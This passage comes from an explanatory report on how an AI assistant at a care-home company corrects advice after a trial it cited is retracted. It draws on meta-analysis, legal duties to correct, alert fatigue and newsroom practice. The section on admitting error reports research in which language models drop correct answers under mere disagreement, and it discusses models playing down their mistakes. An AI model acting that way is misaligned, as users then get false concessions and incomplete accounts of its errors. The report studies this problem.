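About four in five results kept both their direction and their significance. In a smaller study by Possamai and colleagues, summarized by GPnotebook, significance changed in 18 of 173 pooled results. Both findings support treating C1 as weakened rather than false. However, C1 is probably somewhat less likely to hold than the average result, because V pools only five trials, and Xu and colleagues found that results pooled from few studies changed more often.

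The assistant may be able to estimate what is left of V without finding the other four trials. Let RR be the risk ratio, the risk of a fall with the supplement divided by the risk without it, and let SE be the standard error of its logarithm. The simplest way of pooling trials gives each one a weight w = 1/SE², and T can then be subtracted from the total:

ln RR(W) = [w(V) · ln RR(V) − w(T) · ln RR(T)] / [w(V) − w(T)]

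Suppose, using invented numbers, that T reported a risk ratio of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.15, and V reported 0.794 with a standard error of 0.0832. V's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.93, a clear reduction in falls. Subtracting T leaves a risk ratio of 0.90 for the four other trials, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.09. Their combined result still suggests fewer falls, but it is no longer statistically significant because the interval includes 1. Many reviews use a pooling method for which the subtraction isn't exact, and the assistant would then need each trial's result. Reviews often print these results, and where they did, Xu and colleagues could reproduce 95.3 percent of the pooled results they tried.

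The assistant shouldn't wait for a correction to V. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5 percent of the affected reviews in VITALITY were corrected, so if the assistant looked up V's own status in September, it would probably find nothing wrong.

Even a newer review may include a retracted trial. Of the 847 reviews, 38.3 percent came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. If the assistant finds a review from October that confirms C1, it has to check whether that review also includes T.

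The errors can also reach the guidelines that doctors follow. Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews with substantially altered conclusions and found 157 guideline documents that drew on them. In one review, all eight trials behind a result on dizziness from the anti-nausea drug droperidol had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence for that result. A 2014 guideline that used the review called the safety of such drugs well established, citing "valid meta-analyses". But 157 overstates the number of unsound recommendations, because some guidelines used parts of the reviews other than the altered conclusions. The study's estimate that one retracted trial affects about three reviews is an average over only the 312 retracted trials that reviews had pooled, about a quarter of the total. The rest affected no reviews.

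### Telling authors that they relied on retracted work

In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested whether telling people about retractions leads them to correct work that cites the retracted studies. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that cited, as evidence, 27 retracted trials from one research group, and judged that the findings of 45 would probably change without those trials. Two of the 88 had already issued corrections, so the researchers sent emails about the other 86, writing up to three times if nobody answered. They randomized whether the emails went to one author or up to three, and whether they also went to the journal's editor.

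Avenell and colleagues received replies about 44 of the 86 publications. Writing to three authors raised the reply rate from 40 to 62 percent, while including the editor made no clear difference. After a year, corrections had appeared for only nine publications, and neither the choice of recipients nor the size of the likely change affected that number. Because everyone got an email, the trial can't show how many would have acted without one. They conclude that journals should mark such publications until the authors have resolved the problem, much as MemoRepair takes affected items out of service before rebuilding them.

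RetractoBot was a far larger attempt. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided 15,921 retracted papers into two groups. In early 2024, they delivered 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in the first group. Over a year of follow-up, the papers in that group received new citations at practically the same rate as the others (a difference of −0.007, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.055 to 0.041).

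The recipients may still have acted on the message. New citations can come from people who never got an email, and the trial's reported results don't include how many recipients corrected their own papers. The trial also found that 80.6 percent of the 15,667 recipients who answered a survey question had not known about any of the retractions in their email.

### AI assistants and retracted papers

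When the assistant tries to re-derive C1, it may search for evidence on falls and find T again. It can't rely on a language model's own knowledge to recognize retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18 percent of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 16 percent, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 12 percent.

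Asking several models would add little. They tended to identify the same papers, and all three missed 125 of the 161, presumably because their training data overlapped. The models gave only 28 false alarms in nearly 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts. Correct answers often came with wrong explanations, and sometimes a model made up a retraction notice for a sound paper. A model also can't work out a paper's status by reading it critically. When Thelwall asked whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods, every model reported errors in most of the articles.

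Web access helps AI tools detect retractions less than one might expect. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, starting with a general overview of the topic and ending with whether and why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold specifically for research, did not do so for any paper. In the topic overviews, each of the nine tools presented between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning.

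*AI misuse of retracted literature* posed 93 questions drawn from retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the specific paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low count may only mean that it failed to find the retracted papers.

The models in these studies are now old, but the problem persists. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a peer-reviewed study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Of that paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction. ChatGPT also recommended an immunology paper that its journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two examples can't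 establish how often this happens, but they are enough to justify a fixed rule that the software looks up every paper's status before the assistant uses it, regardless of the model's own assessment.

### A flagged paper whose conclusion may survive

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about a prominent 2024 study, in which talking to an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 percent on average. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their criteria for screening participants inconsistently between the article and the published analysis, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.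 *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it published the notice.

An agent that had told someone about this study could keep using the general finding with the concern attached, stop quoting specific figures, and check the journal's page for the outcome. The journal has not retracted the paper, so it would be wrong to withdraw the finding as if it had. Ignoring the notice because the authors are confident would also be wrong, since they have an interest in the outcome. The main conclusion has some independent support, though the exact figures in the original article do not. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

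### What changes when the sender has a list

A journal doesn't know who has read a paper. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *RetractoBot* page says that authors who cite a paper learn of its retraction only if they happen to see the notice. The care-home assistant has a record of the three managers who received its email and of the claims in it, so it can notify them directly. It can also tell them which sentence has lost its support. RetractoBot could tell authors only that a paper they had cited was no longer valid, and left them to work out whether that mattered.

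Managers may also find it easier to act than the authors in Avenell's trial did. A manager can cancel a reorder with a phone call, but correcting a published review means redoing the analysis and getting a journal to publish the result, perhaps years after the team has moved on to other work. Neither trial tested whether acting is easier for managers. Given the nine corrections out of 86, the assistant shouldn't count a delivered message, or even a reply, as a repair. It should check whether the reorder is still scheduled.

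The list also covers only the people the assistant wrote to. If one of the managers copied C1 into a report for the company's board, the board relies on C1 indirectly, like a doctor using a guideline based on a review that pooled T. The assistant has no record that the manager copied C1, just as T's publisher may have no record of V.

The assistant's other advantage is that it can write to the managers on the day it confirms the retraction. It can't shorten the delay before a journal retracts a paper. The retracted trials in VITALITY had been in print for a median of 21 months before their journals withdrew them, which gave reviewers plenty of time to use them.

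## Deciding whom to tell, and when

The three managers may not all need to hear about the retraction straight away. Every message takes time to read, and people who get too many stop reading them.

Telling everyone who received the claim is the simplest policy. The assistant doesn't have to guess who still believes the claim, and anyone can check afterwards that it followed the policy. Telling everyone takes little effort when the claim went to three people in an email, but it would waste a lot of time if the claim went out in a bulletin to 3,000 staff, most of whom never read it.

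Telling only the people for whom the correction matters would avoid this waste. But although the assistant knows who received its email, it rarely knows what they did with it.

The assistant could instead wait until somebody raises the subject again. The correction then interrupts nobody and reaches people who are already thinking about falls. This suits a price that has changed, since the assistant can quote the new one when somebody reorders. Waiting fails when a manager acts on C1 without asking again.

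Telling nobody is reasonable when the claim no longer matters to anyone. If the assistant said a delivery would come at ten and it came at eleven, the managers don't need a correction the next day.

### When to interrupt

A simple rule can help with the choice. Interrupt a person when

r · c · h > k

- r is the chance that the person still relies on the claim.
- c is the chance that a correction would change what they do, if they do rely on it.
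- h is the average harm that this change would avoid.
- k is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose there is an even chance that C1 holds up without T. As in the earlier example, a reorder based on a bad C1 would waste 2,600 dollars, and pausing a good one would cost 50. For a manager who has scheduled that reorder, h is 0.5 × 2,600 − 0.5 × 50, or 1,275 dollars. Suppose also that an interruption costs 15 dollars of a manager's time. The other numbers are invented too:

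| Manager | What the manager is doing | r | c | h | r · c · h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm House | Reordering 200 packs on Monday | 0.9 | 0.8 | $1,275 | $918 |
| Oak House | Might buy 20 more packs | 0.5 | 0.2 | $105 | $10.50 |
| Beech House | Cancelled a weekly balance class because of C1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | $5,000 | $2,100 |

The assistant should interrupt the managers of Elm House and Beech House. Beech House ranks highest, even though its manager isn't buying anything, because its residents have lost a class that may have prevented falls.

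The figure for Oak House is below 15 dollars, but it was calculated as if the assistant knew what the manager has done with C1. If there is a 1 percent chance that she has also cancelled a class, the figure rises by 0.01 × 0.6 × 5,000, or 30 dollars, to 40.50, which is enough to justify an interruption. So when only a few people received a claim and some possible uses of it are dangerous, the rule often favors telling all of them.

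The price rise, by contrast, doesn't justify a separate message. It leaves the Elm House manager's reorder budget 200 dollars short, but she would probably order the packs anyway. With r = 0.9, c = 0.05 and h = 200, the product is only 9 dollars. A sentence about the price in the message about C1 might take only a dollar's worth of her time to read, so the assistant should include it there.

The rule also helps with timing. Suppose the assistant needs two weeks to obtain the four other trials and pool them. Waiting would let it send one message with a clearer answer, but the Elm House reorder goes out on Monday. If the 5,000 dollars of harm at Beech House builds up evenly over 20 weeks, waiting two weeks loses 0.7 × 0.6 × 500, or 210 dollars, far more than the cost of a second message. The assistant should write to both managers now, then write again when it has the result.

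### What the rule leaves out

Suppose the March price was a misprint after all. The company has already paid, so a correction would change nothing, c is close to zero, and under the rule the agent would stay silent. But the managers may have to answer for the figure they approved, so they have a claim to be told whether or not it saves any money. Residents who agreed to take the supplement because a manager told them it prevented falls also have a claim to be told.

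The rule also leaves the sender to judge what matters to the recipient. The assistant may not know that the Oak House manager is about to present the supplement at a conference. A company that finds corrections embarrassing could also justify silence by choosing low values for r and c. The company would be safer deciding which corrections people will always receive before any error occurs.

### Duties to correct in law and the professions

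Several professions and laws already impose such duties. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, has a standard, *AS 2905*, for auditors who learn after signing a report of facts that existed when they signed it. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 covers lawyers who have told a court something false, and the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* uses the same wording.

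Article 19 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, is titled *Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data*. In the U.S. Code, the Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with credit report errors under *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. For dangerous products, *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, quotes section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of American law.

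| Who has the duty | When it applies | Whom they must tell | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The facts would have affected the report, and people relying on it would attach importance to them | People who rely or are likely to rely on it, normally through the client | The time since publication counts |
| Lawyer | The lawyer knows that a material statement was false | The court | Ends when the case is finally over |
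| Organization holding personal data | It has corrected or erased the data, or restricted its use | Every recipient of the data | Not if impossible or disproportionately difficult |
| Credit reporting agency | It has deleted an item as wrong or unverifiable, or marked it as disputed, and the consumer requests notices | Recipients the consumer names | Reports from the last two years for employment, six months for other purposes |
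| Seller of a product | It knows or should know of a substantial risk | People it can identify who are probably unaware and could act on a warning | The risk must justify the burden |

All five duties apply only if the sender knows of the problem (or, for a seller, should know), can reach a recipient, and can make the correction within some limit of time or effort. Only the duties of auditors, lawyers and sellers also depend on how much the error matters. If the assistant had sent a pharmacy the wrong allergy for a resident, Article 19 would require the company to pass on the correction without first working out whether the pharmacy still relied on the old entry.

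The seller's duty most resembles the rule for interrupting, because it weighs the risk against the burden of a warning. In *Jenks*, a man was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car. The only warning about riding there was on the dashboard. The court let the plaintiffs present evidence that the manufacturer should have issued a warning after the sale. The manufacturer argued that the man already knew the danger, but the court held that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume. By that standard, the assistant should assume that the managers haven't heard about T unless it has some sign that they have.

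None of these duties requires proof that the correction will change anyone's decision. The auditing standard requires only that readers would "attach importance" to the information. Under the comments to the lawyers' rule, the court decides what to do about a corrected falsehood, and it may do nothing. A company could likewise have its assistant send the correction to anyone who would probably want to know, and use the rule above only to decide whether to interrupt them with it or put it in a weekly summary.

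C1 may still be true, and a new auditing standard fits it more closely. The PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, includes cases where the auditor never gathered enough evidence for an opinion. The auditor must either obtain the missing evidence or act to stop people relying on the report. This requirement applies unless it is probable that nobody relies on the report, so an auditor who is unsure must assume that somebody does.

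AS 2905 also deals with timing. If the auditor can quickly determine the effect of the new facts, the client issues a revised report. If the next report is due very soon, the client can make the correction there instead. If a revision looks necessary but working out the effect of the new facts will take a long investigation, the client tells people not to rely on the old report and to expect a revised one. The message to the Elm House manager before Monday would be this last kind of notice.

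Under the same standard, auditors should notify the board of directors if the client refuses to disclose the problem, then regulators and the people they know to be relying on the report. Most companies wouldn't want an AI assistant contacting regulators on its own judgment, but they could let it report a refused correction to a named senior person, so that the manager who made the mistake can't suppress it.

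The auditing standard is too lenient for an agent in one respect. Auditors have no duty to keep looking for errors after they sign, unless new information comes to their attention. An agent should keep checking, because it can look up a paper's status with very little effort and may repeat its earlier claim later.

### Alert fatigue

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's record system may interrupt with an alert about an allergy or an interaction with another drug. According to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts. Many of the overrides are justified, but some have contributed to serious harm, including deaths.

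Fatigue from one type of alert may also make doctors less responsive to other types, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical center whose decision support system averaged 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75 percent. If all the significant alerts survived the redesign, their share rose from 8 percent to about a third.

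Relevance to the particular patient seems to matter a great deal. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted the alert 63 percent of the time, a high rate for a drug alert, but only 40 percent of the time when the patient had taken such painkillers before. That leaves 912 of 949 alerts accepted for the other patients, or 96 percent. The clinicians may have reasoned that a drug the patient had already taken was safe enough. Similarly, a manager who has seen fewer falls since March may dismiss a correction about C1, even if something else caused the drop.

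*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* recommends removing ineffective alerts and getting the right information to the right person at the right time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* proposes that alerts should interrupt in proportion to how critical they are. It also found that administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed, while the clinicians who received it wanted it to improve care. A company should therefore judge its assistant's corrections by what the managers did after receiving them, not by how many were sent.

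The evidence for more elaborate remedies is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts, required explanations for overrides, and software that learns which alerts to suppress are feasible, but only single-site studies support this. Nurses may also see more than 20 alerts in a shift, so it isn't clear how far any of this applies to an assistant that sends a few corrections a month.

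The cost of an interruption, k, should include fatigue. Suppose each interruption that turns out not to matter makes a manager 1 percentage point less likely to act on a later correction worth 5,000 dollars. That adds 50 dollars to k, raising it to 65 dollars. The managers of Elm House and Beech House should still hear at once, but the 40.50 dollars for Oak House is now less than k, so its manager can read about T in the weekly summary.

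### Hard cases about recipients

To reach people who got the March email secondhand, such as the company's board, the assistant can search the company's shared documents for the wording of C1 and ask each recipient to pass the correction on. American credit law uses a similar chain, under the same section of the U.S. Code. When a consumer disputes an item through a reseller of credit reports, the agency sends the result to the reseller, which must immediately forward it to the consumer. The people a manager may have forwarded a claim to should also count toward r · c · h, so a manager who no longer uses C1 may still be worth interrupting if she is the only person who can pass the correction to the board.

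Auditors face this problem with shareholders, whose names they usually don't know. The PCAOB has them notify a regulator and ask it to spread the word. The care home's equivalent would be someone who can reach all the staff, such as the head of nursing.

**Recipients who have left.** If the Beech House manager left in July, her successor inherited a timetable without the balance class and may not know why. The successor needs the correction more than the former manager does, and also needs the original claim, which they may never have seen. The assistant should therefore record each recipient's role as well as their name. It usually has no reason to contact the former manager, unless she might use the claim in a way that could hurt someone. In that case, a short note about T would reveal little about the company, because the retraction is public.

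Suppose the assistant had also based its recommendation on one resident's fall history, which turns out to be someone else's. Explaining the correction in full would tell the managers about that person's health. Lawyers' rules conflict on a similar question. The Model Rule requires a lawyer to correct a material falsehood even if this reveals a client's confidential information, but the D.C. Bar's published version makes an exception when the correction would require a prohibited disclosure.

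The assistant can usually avoid the conflict by separating the withdrawal from the reason for it. It can tell the managers that part of the evidence no longer holds and give the details only to a nurse who is allowed to read both residents' files. AS 2905 similarly lets auditors tell outsiders only what is reasonably necessary to explain the effect on the report. If even the withdrawal alone would identify the resident, someone at the company should decide whether the danger justifies sending it.

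**A disputed source.** Suppose the journal hasn't retracted T, but another research group says T's data are wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681s–2*, a company that supplies credit data must say that an item is disputed when it passes on one that the consumer has disputed with it. The assistant can likewise mention the dispute whenever it uses C1.

Whether to interrupt anyone depends on how likely the critics are to be right. If there is a 20 percent chance that C1 will fail, h for the Elm House reorder is 0.2 × 2,600 − 0.8 × 50, or 480 dollars. Multiplied by 0.9 × 0.8, this gives about 346 dollars, which is more than the 65-dollar cost of interrupting her and justifies a message before Monday. At 5 percent, the result is about 59 dollars, just below that cost. An anonymous post with no evidence would warrant an even lower probability, so the assistant needn't write to anyone about it.

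If the journal later clears T, the assistant should tell everyone it warned. Similarly, credit agencies must notify the consumer within five business days of restoring an item they had deleted.

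## Writing and delivering the correction

The assistant now has to write to the managers of Elm House and Beech House. News organizations publish corrections constantly, and their policies cover much of what it needs to know.

### How news organizations correct

The American broadcaster PBS wants a correction to explain the error briefly and give the right information in a form the audience can easily understand. Under PBS's *Be Transparent About Corrections*, producers fix the text of an article and add a note about what was wrong, usually at the top. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) promises that its corrections will also explain what led to the error, how the staff learned of it and when they fixed it, and will include an apology.

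The Associated Press requires the word "correction" and bans euphemisms such as "fixes" and "clarifies", according to its rules as quoted by Poynter (2018). PBS allows "clarification" only when a story left out useful context without getting a fact wrong. The assistant also needs to avoid the word "correction" when its earlier claim was right at the time. If it called the September price rise a correction, the managers would think that the March price had been wrong.

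Editors disagree about whether to repeat the original error. Burch reports in *What happens when a mistake is made?* that Reuters leaves it out, while *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* print it so readers can judge for themselves. One of the experts in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* would also leave out the source of the error, because readers don't care about it. The assistant should include both the error and its source, so the managers can see which of the email's two claims has lost its support and check the correction for themselves.

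### The case against silent edits

Changing a story without a notice fixes it only for new readers. Earlier readers have no reason to come back, and any who do will find a page that contradicts what they remember. *The New York Times* therefore labels a correction even if someone spots the mistake seconds after publication, and Burch quotes the paper as saying, "There is no five-second rule." NPR's *Corrections rock!* (2022) adds that a newsroom shouldn't attach so much shame to errors that journalists hide them with "stealth" corrections. NPR also lists all its corrections in one place. A company could do the same for its assistant, so that a new manager can look up what her predecessor was told.

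Deleting the mistake is no better. Poynter (2013) describes a newspaper that forbids staff to "unpublish" stories. If a senior editor approves a removal, a note explaining why must replace the story. For a wrong tweet, PBS generally recommends taking a screenshot, deleting the tweet and posting a correction that includes the screenshot. This stops the error from spreading but keeps a record of it, much as the assistant withdraws C1 from memory without erasing it.

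An agent can easily make silent edits by accident, because once it has repaired its memory, it starts giving different answers without mentioning the change. If the assistant keeps a shared page of purchasing advice, it should change the page and put a dated note at the top. It can't edit an email it has already sent, but it can reply in the same thread, where anyone who goes back to the old message is likely to see the correction.

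### How many readers a correction reaches

A researcher writing for Nieman Lab examined factual errors reported to ten daily newspapers and found that 97 percent went uncorrected. Yet most American newspaper editors and reporters said in surveys that a correction "always" follows a detected error. The study is old, but the gap between what journalists said and what newspapers did is a good reason for a company to count how many of its assistant's known errors led to a correction message.

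People who saw the original claim may miss the correction. NPR's standards editor gave this as one reason for not reading every correction on air, according to iMediaEthics' *NPR Needs Transparency with Corrections, Public Editor says*. Guess (2015) found that tweets repeating a false claim "completely swamped" those correcting it. Stassen-Berger relays advice to send a correction to every platform where the original appeared.

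Later work on X (formerly Twitter) gives a better idea of how much the delay matters. Volunteers there write Community Notes on misleading posts, and X displays the notes that raters find helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares posts that received notes with an estimate of how the same posts would have done without notes. A note reduced views after it appeared by 13.5 percent, but total views by only 5.5 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.41, so about six in ten views had probably happened before the note appeared.

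### Notices to people who engaged with a false post

Unlike newspapers, platforms record who responded to a post. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later received a note, once the note has been visible for 24 hours. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would send them direct messages instead, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you* (2026). Meta has tested similar notices, as heise online's *Meta extends "Community Notes" test to include ratings and notifications* reports.

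The most encouraging figure for such notices comes from a study commissioned by Avaaz, a campaign group with an interest in the result because it had pressed platforms to alert people exposed to false posts. The study suggested that these corrections could reduce belief in misinformation by 50 to 61 percent. VentureBeat's *Facebook to alert users exposed to coronavirus misinformation* reported the result when Facebook introduced alerts during the pandemic. The figure doesn't show how many people would read an alert among their other notifications.

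The evidence about the people who wrote the posts is firmer. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compares posts whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold for display. Displaying the note raised the odds of deletion by 103 percent. If 10 percent of the posts would have been deleted without a displayed note, about 18 percent would be deleted with one.

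But people who delete a post don't necessarily become more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. The University of Exeter describes an experiment in which researchers replied politely to false political tweets by 2,000 Twitter users, with links to evidence. The corrected users went on to retweet lower-quality, more partisan news, with more toxic language. A stranger's public correction about politics is very different from an email about a supplement. Still, the assistant would do well to write to the managers privately and make clear that the mistake was its own, not theirs.

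X's 24-hour wait is useful because notes can disappear too. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared, and notes about health or politics were especially likely to. The assistant has less to gain from waiting because it has already confirmed the retraction.

### Why people keep using a claim they know is wrong

Corrections usually work on people who see them. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for ISIS. A second feed contained a retraction from CBC, a tweet from someone else questioning the story, both, or neither. The story still seemed accurate to 63.3 percent of people who saw neither, 53.2 percent of those who saw only the tweet questioning it, and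 19.0 percent of those who saw only CBC's retraction.

Adding the outsider's tweet to the retraction made it less effective. CBC admitted in its tweet that the reporting had fallen short, while the outsider only asked how anyone could have published such an unreliable source, so the wording may explain the difference as much as the sender does. Either way, the assistant should state plainly that C1 has lost its support and leave out general comments on the quality of nutrition research.

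The retraction also lowered trust in CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, even when CBC issued it before anyone else had questioned the story. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings would therefore give it a small incentive not to issue corrections.

Even people who accept a correction may keep reasoning from the old claim. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants read that the victims of a bus accident were elderly and then that this was false. The detail still shaped how they interpreted the accident. Chan, in *Countering False Beliefs* (2017), treats the effect as the last barrier to correcting scientific misinformation, after the problem of making notices visible.

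People may keep relying on a retracted claim because the retraction leaves a gap in their understanding of what happened. Suppose a reader was told that the bus passengers were elderly and concluded that few escaped because they were frail. If she then learns only that they weren't elderly, frailty is still the best explanation she has for why so few got out. Giving her another explanation helps. Warning people specifically that a retracted claim may go on influencing them also helps, more than a general warning that news can be wrong, but neither approach removes the effect completely.

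At Elm House, the manager began giving the supplement after a winter with many falls and has seen fewer since. If C1 is unsupported, she will wonder what caused the drop. The assistant can say that falls might have become less frequent after a bad winter anyway. It should present this as a possibility, because stating it as the cause might make the correction more persuasive but would be another unsupported claim.

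People also adjust their beliefs less after a retraction than after equally informative new evidence, apparently because retractions are harder to think through. If the assistant only writes "Please disregard the trial", the manager has to work out which conclusions still hold. The assistant should work that out for her and tell her what it now believes.

### A template and two versions

A correction from an agent should cover five things:

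1. What the agent said, and when.
2. What has changed, with the source and its date.
3. What the agent now believes, and how firmly.
4. What the agent or the company did because of the claim.
5. What the reader should do.

Here is a poor version for the manager of Elm House:

> **Update on nutritional supplementation guidance**
>
> Recent changes in the literature affect some of the evidence we discussed earlier. Recommendations may change as the evidence continues to develop. We apologize for any inconvenience.

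All of this is true, but she could read it on Thursday and still place the order on Monday. It doesn't identify the email, the claim or the trial, and "update" suggests that the March advice was right when she got it. This version is better:

> **Correction: please hold Monday's order for 200 supplement packs.** I no longer have good evidence that the supplement reduces falls. On March 2, I told you that it does, based on a trial and a review. On September 8, the journal retracted the trial because the researchers could not produce their records of falls (see the journal's notice [link]). The review includes the same trial, so it is affected too. I should have told you in March that my two sources overlapped. The supplement may still help. The review also covers four other trials, which I haven't read yet, and I will write again by September 24 with what they show. Elm House has had fewer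 falls since the spring, but you started the supplement after a bad winter, so the number might have dropped anyway. I also ordered 200 packs in March because I thought the supplement reduced falls. The notice doesn't mention any harm, so residents can finish the open packs, but please keep the rest sealed. If you changed anything else because of my March email, please tell me, and if you forwarded it, please forward this too. The price I gave you was right in March, but a pack has cost 13 dollars since September 1, so 200 would now cost 2,600 dollars.

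The request comes first because a busy manager may read only the subject line and the opening. The message to Beech House would contain the same facts but open by asking the manager to restart the balance class.

The sentence about overlapping sources is easy to leave out. The assistant could not control the journal's retraction, but it did present one trial as two pieces of evidence. If the email mentioned only the retraction, the managers would not learn that the assistant can make this kind of mistake, and might trust its next list of sources too much.

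### Whether a model will admit an error

Language models can often be easily persuaded to say they were wrong, even when they were right. On November 16, 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how the researchers challenged 15 models on questions they had answered correctly, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model changed some answers. About eight in ten of these changes came at the first sign of disagreement. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026).

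An admission of error from a model like this is weak evidence that the claim was wrong. Suppose the model is right on 90 percent of its claims and a user challenges all of them. Suppose it then admits error on 35 percent of its right claims, roughly in line with the report, and on 90 percent of its wrong ones, which is an invented figure. Out of every 100 claims, it would admit error on 31.5 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so only about 22 percent of its admissions would concern real errors.

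A correction should cite the source that changed. The March email relied on T, and the journal's page now shows that T is retracted. Anyone can check both facts, whatever the model's tone. If a manager writes only "I don't think that's right", the support for C1 hasn't changed. The assistant can say what the claim is based on, ask what she has seen, and keep the claim. But if she writes that she has just counted the packs and found 120, her message is a new source, and the assistant should take it into account.

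The same weakness could undo a correction. The Elm House manager might reply that falls are down, that she is sure the supplement works, and that the order should go ahead. A model that gives in at the first objection might agree with her and start repeating C1. To prevent this, the software around the model can keep C1 withdrawn until somebody supplies new evidence. The manager may still decide to place the order, but the assistant shouldn't tell her that the evidence supports it.

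Software can also keep a model from playing down its mistakes. It can copy the original claim, its date and the changed source from the March record into the draft, and block any message that lacks one of them. The third part of the template, the assistant's current conclusion and confidence level, still depends on the model's judgment. The strongest systems in the UNESCO tests correctly judged whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If a correction could change residents' care, a nurse or another qualified person should check the stated conclusion and confidence level before the message is sent.

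## Undoing actions taken on a withdrawn claim

Even after the managers learn that C1 has lost its support, the company still has the packs it bought because of C1. How much of that purchase the assistant can undo depends on what has happened to the packs since March and what the supplier will agree to.

### Reversible, compensable or neither

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how fully an agent can undo them. Some are *reversible*, meaning another action exactly undoes them. Others are only *compensable*, meaning another action can produce an acceptable situation but not restore the old one. The rest are neither, or would take prohibitive effort to offset.

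| Action | Usual class | What can change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file | Reversible | Nobody can restore the old version without a saved copy |
| Placed order | Compensable, by a return | The agent may be able to cancel it completely before the supplier processes it |
| Payment | Compensable, by a refund | The recipient may refuse |
| Sent email | Neither | A correction can change what readers believe, but they have still read the email |
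| Deleted record | Neither | A backup or a grace period makes it reversible |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: a full record of that state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The paper's draft registry rates 536 agent tools from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe than the registry's. Companies should therefore check a tool's rating against their own backups and permissions.

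A reversible action can become harder to undo once other people have built on it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

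The same problem occurred in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had added since. In Git, which stores successive versions of files, a command that undoes the latest version removed the colleague's version from the branch and kept the agent's. These were small local tests without simultaneous edits, but they show why an undo should be followed by checking both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

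### Sagas

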